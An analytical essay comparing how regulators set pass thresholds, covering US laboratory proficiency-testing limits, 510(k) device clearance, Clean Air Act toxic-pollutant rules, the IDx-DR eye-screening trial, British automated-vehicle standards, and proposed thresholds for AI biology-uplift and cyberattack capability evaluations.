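One commenter complained that estimates of biological variation were in flux and possibly too wide. CMS replied that errors in them would have made no difference to the proposed limits, because simulations had eliminated any limit that was too tight to be workable. It set a limit tighter than the minimal biological threshold only when the programmes' data supported this. In answering the complaint, CMS also conceded that laboratories' current performance ultimately determined the limits. In effect, it aimed for limits that 98% to 99% of laboratories already met on any one sample.

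A low miss rate under the new limits is therefore not evidence that laboratories are good enough. A later change in the rate would be more informative, because the limits stay fixed while laboratories get better or worse.

### Where the objections moved a limit

CMS received 107 public comments on its 2019 proposal. The table shows the outcome for six analytes. The old limits come from Westgard QC's *2025 CLIA Acceptance Limits for Proficiency Testing* and from CMS.

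| Analyte | Old limit | Proposed in 2019 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Amylase, a digestive enzyme | 30% | 15% | 20% |
| Immunoglobulin A, an antibody | – | 15% | 20% |
| HbA1c, used to diagnose and monitor diabetes | Not in the scheme | 10% | 8% |
| LDL cholesterol | Not in the scheme | 20% | 20% |
| Lead in blood | 10% or 4 µg/dL, whichever is greater | 10% or 2 µg/dL, whichever is greater | As proposed |

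The proposed 10% limit for HbA1c drew the most protest. Many commenters wanted 6%, and several wanted 5%. A national programme had spent years working with manufacturers to make the test more accurate, and commenters feared that manufacturers would let accuracy slip if the government accepted errors of 10%. CMS asked the proficiency testing programmes to re-score their results at 5%, 6%, 8% and 10%. Laboratories did better than in the earlier simulations, so CMS set the limit at 8%.

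For LDL cholesterol, commenters asked for a limit of 12%, the accuracy target of the National Cholesterol Education Program. CMS ran new simulations and kept 20%, which it said was appropriate for scoring. It did not dispute the 12% target on medical grounds. An expert body's target doesn't prove what patients need, but if they do need 12%, the limit is eight percentage points too lenient.

CMS treated lead differently. Because even small amounts can harm children, it halved the error it allows at low concentrations. Commenters warned that some testing machines would not meet the new limit. CMS answered that manufacturers would have time to improve them and that laboratories might switch to more accurate methods. It was willing to set a limit that some existing equipment could not meet when it had a definite public-health reason.

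Percentage limits caused problems at low concentrations more generally, because they shrink with the quantity measured and can require a precision that no method achieves and no doctor needs. The old rule for glucose set the limit at 10% for higher levels but at a fixed 6 mg/dL below 60 mg/dL. After the comments, CMS set concentration limits of this sort for 13 analytes. Commenters had pointed out that programmes would otherwise avoid sending samples with low concentrations. Leaving out hard cases can make a scheme easy to pass even if its limits are strict.

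### Why fixed limits discourage shopping for an easy programme

The width of the old three-standard-deviation limits depended on how much results varied within a laboratory's peer group. In a group with a standard deviation of 1%, a laboratory would fail if its result was more than 3% off, while in a group with a standard deviation of 5%, it could be 14% off and pass. The rule therefore penalised laboratories for buying a precise machine that other careful laboratories also used.

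Laboratories choose their own programme, and eight were approved when CMS published the final rule. If limits depended on the participants' results, a laboratory could look for a programme that was easier to pass, and a programme that wanted to keep its customers would have little reason to object. CMS gave this as one of its reasons for preferring fixed limits, which are the same in every programme and at every event. Fixed limits also work better for small groups, because a standard deviation calculated from a dozen results can change a lot by chance from one event to the next. Only one analyte, the count of different types of white blood cell, still has a limit in standard deviations.

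Even with fixed limits, laboratories have some opportunity to shop for a lenient programme, because programmes define peer groups by their own policies and select their own samples. In microbiology, where the score combines several kinds of task, one programme told CMS that the proposed scoring left room for interpretation and that laboratories might choose the programme that interpreted it most favourably. A uniform acceptance limit works best when target values and sample difficulty are also uniform.

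### What a miss rate means for one laboratory

The miss rate that CMS aimed for applies to single samples, while sanctions depend on events. Let *m* be the chance that a laboratory misses any one sample, and assume that its errors are independent, so that missing one sample makes it no more likely to miss the next. It fails an event if it misses at least two of the five samples, which has the probability

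*f* = 1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>5</sup> − 5*m*(1 − *m*)<sup>4</sup>.

The two terms subtracted are the chances of missing none and of missing exactly one. The chance of failing at least two events out of three is then

*u* = 3*f*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *f*) + *f*<sup>3</sup>.

| Samples missed (*m*) | Chance of failing one event (*f*) | Chance of failing at least two of three (*u*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 0.004% |
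| 5% | 2.3% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 8.1% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 26% | 17% |
| 50% | 81% | 91% |

A laboratory that gets 2% of its samples wrong has almost no chance of being rated "unsuccessful". One that gets 20% wrong will probably avoid that rating for a year, and its chance of receiving it over two years (six events) is only about 37%. The scheme reliably catches laboratories that get about half their samples wrong.

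With a limit of 8% and no bias, a laboratory that misses 2% of its albumin samples has a random error of about 3.4%, roughly twice the 1.6% that the desirable biological standard allows. A laboratory that misses 20% has a random error of about 6.2%, nearly twice the natural variation within a patient, and still passes about three events in four. Any bias that the peer group conceals would add further error.

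The regulator has reason to be cautious because sanctions apply analyte by analyte, and a large laboratory is tested on dozens of analytes, each with its own chance of a false fail. If 36,000 laboratories each reported 50 analytes and missed 2% of samples, about 80 of them would be unsuccessful in at least one analyte over three events. If they missed 5%, about 2,600 would be. A modest tightening of the limits could therefore multiply the number of laboratories facing sanctions, though this example treats all laboratories alike and real ones vary in size.

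Real errors aren't independent either. CMS notes that failures are not randomly distributed across laboratories, which makes it hard to predict how many will fail. Suppose that 95% of laboratories miss 1% of samples and the rest miss 21%. The average is still 2%, but about 1.5% of laboratories fail an event, nearly four times the figure in the table. Nearly all of those failures come from the bad laboratories, which is reassuring because those are the ones that should fail. Errors can also cluster within an event. If a machine is badly calibrated on the day, all five samples may be wrong, and a laboratory that misses 2% of its samples in this way fails 2% of its events. The table therefore probably understates how often laboratories fail.

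More samples or more events would separate good laboratories from bad ones faster. CMS considered adding events but decided against it because they would cost more and identify problems only slightly earlier.

### Westgard's charge and the regulator's dilemma

Sten Westgard (2019), in *Contemplating the Consequences of New CLIA Goals*, objected that the limits would keep 98% to 99% of laboratories in compliance. He called this hardly a radical improvement and thought it merely kept the scheme from going out of date.

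He treats the miss rate as the share of laboratories rejected, but it is the share that miss a given sample. For a single analyte, the scheme is more lenient than he suggests, since a laboratory can miss a sample in every event and never fail. Across dozens of analytes, more laboratories will fail at least one. But his main point still holds. CMS chose limits that nearly all laboratories could already meet, and said it was trying to avoid "too many unsuccessful performances".

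Westgard explains this with the "regulator's dilemma", an idea he attributes to the safety expert James Reason. However tough regulators may sound, they have a stake in the survival of the industry they inspect. If they shut down many laboratories, patients might go without tests, and the protests and lobbying would be fierce either way. So the rules have to be strict enough to remove some bad laboratories but loose enough to let the vast majority carry on.

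The record of the 2022 rule fits this account fairly well. CMS wrote that it should not impose a requirement that limits access to critically important testing, and it loosened several proposed limits after complaints. Concern for access doesn't necessarily mean that CMS was protecting the industry, however. A regulator that cared only about patients would also weigh access, because a rural hospital that can no longer test for a heart attack may serve its patients worse than one whose test is somewhat inaccurate.

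CMS also has more flexibility than the dilemma implies. Because a sanction can apply to one analyte, a laboratory that fails on cholesterol tests need not close. The rule gave everyone two years to prepare, so a limit that many laboratories would have failed in 2022 might have caused much less disruption by 2024. The lead limit shows that CMS could use this flexibility when it wanted to. The dilemma is a good argument against suddenly tightening every limit, but it does little to justify leaving most of them alone for three decades.

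### Did compulsory testing make laboratories better?

Defenders of the scheme can cite a study by Howerton and colleagues of US proficiency results from 1994 to 2006. According to CMS, the study found that performance improved somewhat for almost all the analytes examined after testing became compulsory for every type of laboratory. Performance improved more in laboratories that had not previously had to take part. Failure rates for the analytes in the scheme are now roughly the same across types of laboratory.

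The comparison between the two groups is the most useful part of this evidence. Better machines would have helped both the hospitals already in the scheme and the clinics new to it, so the clinics' larger gain suggests, but doesn't prove, that compulsory testing did some good. The clinics started from a lower level and had more room to improve. They also had to learn how to handle the samples and fill in the reports, and CMS lists this familiarity among the causes of better scores, so some of their gain may not reflect better testing of patients.

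Even if the whole gain were real, it would show that taking part in proficiency testing helps, not that the limits are set correctly. A laboratory that learns its result was 7% off can fix its machine whether or not a 7% error passes. When a commenter objected that no study had documented that proficiency testing reduces errors, CMS agreed that its value is hard to quantify, though it still considers the tests useful for finding poor laboratories. The improvement also weakens the case for the old limits, because as laboratories became more accurate, limits that had once been demanding for some became easy for nearly all.

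### A score that nobody should use as a goal

CMS also answers its critics by citing its rule that the limits are only for scoring. It uses them to identify laboratories that are less accurate than their peers. A laboratory should base its accuracy goals on clinical needs and on the claims in the manufacturer's approved labelling.

Westgard calls this position "absurd on its face". He accepts that no single set of goals could suit every laboratory, since patients and clinical needs differ. But in practice, laboratories rarely set their own goals and instead adopt the ones inspectors use to judge them. Laboratories in the US and abroad adopted the 1992 limits in this way. Two commenters told CMS that laboratories were using its limits to set their quality controls and to check new methods. CMS agreed that this happens and repeated that laboratories must not do it.

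The distinction is reasonable. A grader with only a few processed samples may need a wider limit than a doctor would want, because the samples add errors of their own. In the HbA1c simulations, laboratories that received processed samples did worse than those that received samples resembling fresh blood, especially with limits below 10%. A limit of 6% would probably have failed some laboratories whose work on patients was good enough. Part of the gap between an acceptance limit and patients' needs can therefore be a fair allowance for an imperfect test. To measure that part, programmes would have to send the same laboratories both kinds of sample and compare the results.

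But CMS can't use this defence and also present a pass as a sign of adequate care. One of its arguments for fixed limits was that standard deviations are poorly suited to judging whether results are accurate enough for clinical use, and it expects the new limits to hold laboratories accountable for clinically appropriate results. If the limits only identify laboratories that lag behind their peers, a patient learns from a pass only that the laboratory is not unusually bad, which is still worth knowing, especially where a few laboratories are very bad.

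A programme can reduce the confusion by publishing more than one grade. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) accredits laboratories and runs the largest proficiency testing programme. Since 2025, it has given each HbA1c result two grades, one against the federal limit of 8% and one against its own limit of 6%. A laboratory whose result is off by 7% can therefore see that it met the federal limit but not CAP's.

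## Pass thresholds in medical devices, air pollution and automated driving

US regulators set the limits for clinical laboratories at a level that nearly all laboratories already met. Other regulators have based theirs on different benchmarks from current practice, such as one product already on sale, the cleanest factories in an industry, or a good human driver. The 2018 trial of IDx-DR, an AI system for eye screening, used fixed numbers instead.

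| Regime | Who sets the threshold | What a candidate has to match |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance of medical devices, US | Congress wrote the test and the FDA applies it | One device already legally on sale |
| Toxic air pollutants, US | The Environmental Protection Agency, using a formula from Congress | The best-performing 12% of existing sources, then a limit on the remaining risk |
| IDx-DR trial, US | The company, before the trial and with the FDA's involvement | 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity |
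| Automated vehicles, Great Britain | The Secretary of State for Transport, within bounds set by Parliament | A careful and competent human driver |

### Matching a device already on sale

Most medical devices of moderate risk reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer picks a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and argues that its own device is "substantially equivalent". According to the FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), the agency first checks that the two devices have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. The pass threshold is therefore the performance of a single product that the manufacturer proposes.

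The first predicates were devices on sale before 28 May 1976, when Congress created the current system. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (Institute of Medicine, 2011), a review requested by the FDA, found that nobody had ever systematically assessed whether those devices were safe or effective. The report also notes that a 1990 law let newer devices serve as predicates. The FDA could then clear a device by comparing it with one it had cleared the same way.

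Devices can get worse over a chain of such comparisons. Suppose the tests can't detect a drop in accuracy smaller than two percentage points. Each new device could be almost two points less accurate than its predicate without anyone noticing, and the fifth successor could be almost ten points less accurate than the original. Devices often improve from one generation to the next, but 510(k) doesn't require them to.

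The committee concluded that 510(k) could not become a real check on safety and effectiveness as long as a device only had to match any previously cleared one. It recommended that the FDA gather the information needed to design a replacement, which Congress would then enact. It also reported that, of the devices with new technological features that reached a decision in fiscal years 2005 to 2007, the FDA found 99.5% equivalent to their predicates. This figure is weak evidence of leniency, since manufacturers may submit only devices they expect to pass. A better reason for doubt is that no one independently assessed the first predicates.

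The committee objected that clearance couldn't show whether a device was safe. It did not find that cleared devices were unsafe, nor did it believe that unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis. Decades of use gave it some confidence in the older devices, and the data collected after sale were too poor to settle the matter.

The FDA rejected the main recommendation at once. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, said that 510(k) "should not be eliminated" and that US devices had a strong safety record, according to BioSpace's *FDA to Seek Public Comment on IOM Recommendations*. The agency invited public comments on the report but stated in the Federal Register (2011) that this did not mean it agreed with the conclusions.

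Later changes left the test largely intact. One change made some old devices ineligible as predicates by moving them into the highest-risk class. The FDA had done this to 1,477 devices since 2012, according to a law firm's account on JD Supra. Even so, about 20% of the devices cleared by comparison from 2015 through 2018 relied on a predicate more than ten years old, according to *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D., on how modern predicates can*. The FDA proposed to publish a list of the devices that relied on these older predicates, to encourage manufacturers to choose newer ones.

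After public comments, the agency decided that age was a poor guide. An old implant may have years of evidence behind it, while old software may lack modern protection against cyberattacks. Its 2023 draft guidance asks manufacturers to prefer predicates that were tested with well-established methods, perform at least as well as expected, and have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still lists it as under construction.

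In 2019 the FDA made a more promising change by adding an optional route for well-understood types of device. *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D. and Jeff Shuren, M.D., Director* explains that manufacturers on this route can meet performance criteria that the FDA has set or recognised, instead of testing their device against an older one (a predicate). The agency can base those criteria on modern technology and revise them, which it can't do with a predicate's performance. But a manufacturer that prefers an easier comparison can still use the traditional route.

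### The cleanest 12%, then the remaining risk

The US Clean Air Act also bases its limits for toxic pollutants, such as benzene and mercury, on current practice, but it uses the best performers. Under Section 112, which Congress rewrote in 1990, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sorts factories and other sources into categories and collects data on their emissions. For existing sources, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%, or by the best five in a category of fewer than 30. A new source must match the best-controlled similar source. The EPA may set limits stricter than these minimums after weighing the cost, but it can't use cost to justify weaker ones.

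Regulators can set very different limits from the same data on current practice. Suppose 100 plants emit 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 units of a pollutant for the same output. A limit set at the average of the best 12, which is 6.5 units, would require 94 plants to cut their emissions. A regulator who wanted 98% of plants to pass, as the US laboratory regulator did for single test samples, would set the limit at 98 units, and only two plants would have to cut theirs.

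The first limit can still be lenient. If no plant in an industry controls a pollutant well, even the best 12% are dirty, and people living nearby may be at risk even when every plant complies. Congress therefore requires the EPA to assess the remaining risk within eight years of setting the first limit, and to tighten the limit if the public needs more protection to have "an ample margin of safety". For substances that may cause cancer, the law requires this review if the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk is still one in a million or more.

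In the second step, the EPA assesses what people can safely breathe, regardless of what the industry has achieved. This still involves judgement. The EPA generally treats a lifetime cancer risk of up to about one in 10,000 as acceptable, then weighs cost and feasibility when deciding how much further to reduce it. In 2006 it reviewed its limits for plants that make organic chemicals and left them unchanged, though some people's risk was above one in a million. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2008.

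The EPA later concluded that ethylene oxide, which some of these plants emit, causes cancer at much lower doses than it had thought, and in 2024 it tightened the limits. A new survey of the best plants would not have revealed that the original limits were too lenient. Even risk-based limits protect people only if the government enforces them, and in 2025 President Trump exempted some of the plants from the new requirements for two years.

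The Act also requires the EPA to review its limits at least every eight years in light of new methods of controlling pollution. This review keeps the limits from the first step up to date, while the risk review checks whether they were strict enough to begin with.

### Pass marks fixed before a trial

IDx-DR had no predicate device to match. The system examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, diabetes-related retinal damage that can cause blindness, and decides without a doctor whether the patient should see a specialist. Before testing the system for approval, the company set two pass marks. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system identifies, had to exceed 85%. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, had to exceed 82.5%.

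The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in the US. Because the system was meant for ordinary clinics, staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures after a short training. Specialists at an independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same patients, and their grades were used as the correct answers. In 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Abràmoff had founded the company that made the system, which is a good reason to value pass marks fixed before the results were known.

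Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had the disease, so the 2.2-percentage-point margin on sensitivity amounts to about four patients. The 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could plausibly have been below the pass mark. If the rule had required the whole interval to lie above 85%, the system would have failed. The system also could not grade the images of about 4% of patients, and neither rate includes them.

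The pass marks seem to reflect the company and the FDA's joint judgement of what a screening test should achieve, rather than a study of how many people would lose their sight at each level of error. They were also stricter than current practice. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found between 33% and 73% of cases, measured against a similar standard. A regulator that only required the system to match those doctors could have accepted one that missed more than a quarter of cases.

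The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 through the De Novo route, which is for new types of device that have no predicate. IDx-DR then became a predicate itself, and in 2020 a rival, EyeArt, obtained 510(k) clearance by comparison with it. This started another chain of comparisons, but the first device in this chain had been carefully tested in a trial with a pass mark it had to meet.

Most AI devices now enter the US market through 510(k) clearance. The FDA had authorised more than 1,600 AI devices by September 2026, with radiology the largest field, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) cites a report in the medical journal *JAMA* that clearance does not necessarily require evidence that patients do better. It also describes a study of roughly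 1,000 cleared AI devices, in which most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had never been through clinical testing, and many recalls came within a year of clearance. These findings show that clearance alone is limited evidence that a device works, but without the recall rate for clinically tested devices, they don't prove that testing would have prevented the recalls.

Generative AI makes the comparison with a predicate harder still, because users can ask such a device almost anything and its answers vary. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on these devices in August. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes one idea in it, which is to judge the devices much as medical schools and licensing boards judge doctors. A device would first take tests of clinical knowledge, safety and communication. The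 manufacturer would then have to show that it works in real or realistic conditions, using anything from a check against old patient records to a randomised trial. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) adds that the agency may accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, including repeated tests. The discussion paper does not commit the FDA to any of these ideas.

### Turning a good driver into a test

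The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to write a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. The principles must be designed to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads are safer than they would be without the vehicles. Careful and competent is also the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

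The careful and competent driver is a higher benchmark than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, the government proposes to set the standard at this level, though the Act would allow a higher one. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard that can be measured. A draft United Nations regulation uses the same benchmark, and a stricter British rule could delay vehicles that would save lives.

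Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought the standard too low for machines that never tire. The government cites research that gives them some support. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the US, found that its taxis had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. The comparison is mainly with average drivers, and on American roads, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful British driver. But if other companies do as well, a human benchmark may soon be easy to meet.

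The department considered two numerical tests for the standard, a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or performance equal to that of the safest few per cent of them, and rejected both. British trials are too small to give statistically meaningful results. If careful drivers had one serious crash every 10 million miles, for example, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without one before a regulator could be 95% confident that it was no worse. Crash rates also differ between types of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. Above all, a minister has to decide before the vehicles are on the road in large numbers, which is before the crash statistics are available.

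The department would test behaviour instead. Members of the public in its workshops had also described good driving by what drivers do rather than how rarely they crash. The draft's ten principles include obeying traffic law, keeping control of the vehicle, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, and interacting safely with pedestrians and emergency services. To turn such principles into tests, Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. They will apply it first to commercial pilot schemes and expect to use it later for full authorisation. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach with a more specific benchmark, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

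An examiner can see whether a car slows down for a child near the kerb, and simulation can repeat the scene in rain or at night. But the draft principles don't set how often a vehicle may get this wrong. A learner in Great Britain can pass the driving test with up to 15 minor faults and no serious or dangerous ones. The framework for vehicles will need similar limits on errors, and whoever writes them will decide much of the pass threshold that applies in practice.

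Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, consider the draft's wording that vehicles should "be considerate around" vulnerable road users weaker than the standard of a careful and competent driver. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, techUK, a trade association for technology companies, supports the choice of behaviours over numerical targets but asks for further guidance on how officials will apply the principles.

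The department assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible, but a machine can drive well in every situation an examiner thinks of and still make mistakes that no person would make. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the government to assess the whole fleet's safety every year and publish its conclusions. The draft also requires anyone who compares a vehicle with human drivers to use data from similar places and from drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Otherwise, a company could claim to meet the standard because its vehicles drive more safely than the average driver.

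Little of this has been tried in practice. The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, with the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). London's first robotaxi service, which runs the British company Wayve's cars through Uber, still has a person in the driver's seat. The law requires one because the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). The permit for driverless services remains unused.

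### Why some thresholds rise and others freeze

Congress based both 510(k) and the first step of the Clean Air Act on current practice, but only the Clean Air Act forces most of an industry to improve. One reason is that the Clean Air Act requires matching the best 12%, which is hard for nearly everyone else, while 510(k) lets a device maker choose any eligible predicate, including a mediocre one. A threshold set at the level of the weakest acceptable product can stay the same for decades while the best products improve. Medical devices may well have improved greatly since 1976 without 510(k) requiring it.

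The Clean Air Act applies to plants that are already running, so an old plant has to meet its requirements or close, while 510(k) applies to new devices. A device that passed years ago can stay on sale and serve as a predicate unless the FDA acts against it. The limits for US laboratories also apply to existing laboratories, but few had to improve to meet them.

Even a demanding reference point goes out of date unless someone has a duty to revisit it. The EPA must review its limits on a schedule fixed in law, considering both better technology and the harm that remains. The FDA has mostly relied on persuasion to modernise predicates, and its advice on choosing them was still unfinished three years after the draft. Britain's annual report on automated vehicles could work as a second step, since it must cover actual safety on the road. But the Act does not automatically tighten the standard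 in response to the report, and human drivers will not improve as fast as the software. If ministers leave the standard unchanged, within a few years a pass may show only that a vehicle drives as well as a careful person, when much safer vehicles are on sale.

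## Setting the threshold for an AI system

Testers can compare a self-driving car with a careful human driver. General-purpose AI has no such standard of good behaviour, and one system may help with thousands of tasks, so a regulator has to start from a harm and work out a numerical threshold from it. The steps are easy to list, but the threshold can still involve a good deal of guesswork.

### From a harm to a number

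*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends a sequence of steps for designing tests of dangerous abilities. The regulator first decides which decision the test will inform and which harm it should help to prevent. Analysts then identify an ability that the harm depends on, preferably one that attackers now lack. They choose a task that can be scored to represent the ability, and then set the score at which the ability becomes dangerous. A regulator could adapt these steps to test a safeguard, measuring how well the safeguard works instead of what the model can do.

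In Gekker and colleagues' example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that software developers might use to attack the critical infrastructure where they work. These insiders can already program and know the site, so the AI doesn't need to be tested on either. Many of them probably can't spread malicious code from one computer to the rest of the network. As a stand-in for that ability, testers can take code that the AI writes for this purpose and run it against the security products that such sites have to use. The threshold in the example is code that spreads and causes damage in 10% of attempts.

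They want every such threshold to be reasonably convenient to measure. There should also be a reason to think that a model at that level makes the harm more likely, and experts should be able to agree from the results whether the model has reached it. The 10% figure is easy to measure and agree on, since testers only have to count how often the code works. Its link to the harm is weaker, because the right number depends on how many attempts an attacker gets, which no test of the code can show. If an insider can make ten independent attempts unnoticed, code that works 10% of the time will succeed at least once in about 65% of cases, and the threshold looks lenient. If the first failure gets the insider caught, the chance of success stays at 10%.

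The scoring also has to match the harm. A model that carries out nine tenths of an attack and fails at the last step scores zero if only complete attacks count. That score is fair if the worry is an AI acting alone, but misleading if a human attacker could complete the last step.

Gekker and colleagues insist that experts should agree on the threshold while they design the test, because a dispute does more damage once the results are in. If a model has already scored 12%, its developer will find reasons to prefer a threshold of 15%. The regulator should also write down the reasons for the threshold, so that others can see when it needs to change. For example, a threshold that assumes sites use certain security products is out of date once the sites replace them.

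### What a trial with 153 novices can support

A need-based threshold for biology would depend on how much AI helps people do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of this question. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off.

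Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. Because so few people completed all three, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that the uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the chance of success, was about 1.4 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have somewhat reduced novices' chance of success or more than doubled it.

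If a regulator had decided in advance that a two-fold uplift was too much, the verdict on these models would depend on the rule's wording.

| The models pass if | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI users do not complete the core tasks significantly more often | Pass |
| The best estimate of the uplift is below 2 | Pass |
| The chance that the uplift exceeds 2 is no more than 10% | Narrow fail |
| The whole 95% interval lies below 2 | Fail |

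The third verdict comes from a rough calculation on the published interval, which puts the chance of an uplift above 2 at about 13%.

The first rule is the most dangerous of the four. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people finished. The rule would therefore pass a model with that effect nearly two times in three. It would also give developers a reason to run small trials, since a trial with 20 people would rarely find a significant effect. The fourth rule requires the developer to show that the uplift is small, so a developer who wants to pass has to pay for a large enough trial.

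In the trial, these models probably gave novices no more than a 2.62-fold uplift on a typical task, so a regulator with a limit of 3 could have passed the models with reasonable confidence. But nobody has shown that a three-fold uplift is tolerable, and Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on how much uplift is meaningful. A ratio leaves out the starting chance of success, so a rise from one in a million to three in a million counts the same as a rise from 5% to 15%. It also leaves out how many people would try and how much harm each success would do.

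The regulator would also have to say whether the limit applies to one task or to the whole sequence. A 1.4-fold gain on each of three independent tasks would multiply to a gain of about 2.7-fold over the sequence. In this trial, the model's estimate for the sequence was 1.32, so the gains evidently did not multiply across tasks.

Expert predictions would have been a poor basis for the threshold. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it would complete the sequence. Outside forecasters expected 12% and 27%. A regulator relying on either prediction might have failed any AI whose users succeeded more than 20% of the time, but the success rate of AI users in the trial was far below that.

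The researchers also had to loosen a standard after the trial began. Participants needed to measure small volumes of liquid to within 5% before moving on, but so few managed it that the researchers added a looser limit of 10% on the second day. They disclosed the change, which affected only who could start the next tasks. In an audit, loosening a standard because too many were failing would change the verdict.

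A pass on this evidence would go out of date quickly. The models are now more than a year old, 40% of the participants who had AI access never showed the AI a photograph of their work, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. More skilled users or newer models might do much better.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, looked for a minimum threshold in biology that all the leading companies could share, and concluded that nobody can set one yet. They found no test that covers the whole path from plan to harm, leaves room above the best models' scores, and has the backing of several organisations. They could only outline a future rule, which resembles the third row of the table. A model would need extra safeguards if its estimated uplift exceeded a limit such as 2 at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios, and if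 that uplift came at the stages that now stop most people, such as practical laboratory work. The rule includes the second condition because better answers to textbook questions may change little.

Anthropic has used an uplift limit of 2 in its own trials of how much its models help people write laboratory plans. Anterola and colleagues report an uplift of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, just below the limit. The trials were small and the figures came without confidence intervals, so we can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. A threshold needs a margin for this uncertainty, because without one a verdict near the limit is close to chance.

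### A threshold at the first completed attack

Regulators have more evidence to use in cybersecurity, because testers can let a model attempt a whole attack on a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulation called "The Last Ones", in which the attacker must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), testers score progress by nine milestones and give a model up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that it reads and writes.

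Anterola and colleagues propose a simple minimum, or "floor", for this simulation. A model needs extra safeguards if it completes the whole attack even once with a budget of 100 million tokens. Testers must fix the number of attempts and the software around the model in advance. In an audit, a model would pass this check only if it failed to complete the attack in every attempt.

| Model | Released | Complete attacks | Average steps out of 32 |
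|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 of 15 (5 runs with the full budget) | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10; newer version 6 of 10 | 22 |

The proposed threshold falls between the models of February and those of April. With it, the regulator doesn't have to defend a particular percentage, and small differences between test rounds don't change whether a model passes. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives AISI's first result for GPT-5.5 as two completions in ten attempts, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives three. Under a 25% threshold, GPT-5.5 would have passed with two completions and failed with three.

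Anterola and colleagues try to guard against flukes by requiring the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. This adds no protection, because a single completion is always enough to meet the requirement. The lower end is about 0.3% after one success in ten attempts, and it would still be above zero after one success in a thousand. A model therefore becomes more likely to fail the more attempts it gets.

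Still, there is good reason to worry about a single success. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so a criminal could easily afford a hundred attempts. A criminal could also afford longer runs. A billion tokens would cost about $850, and AISI expects that models would do better with more than 100 million, so a model that never succeeds on the testers' budget might succeed on an attacker's. If the aim is to prevent harm, the testing budget should reflect what attackers can spend.

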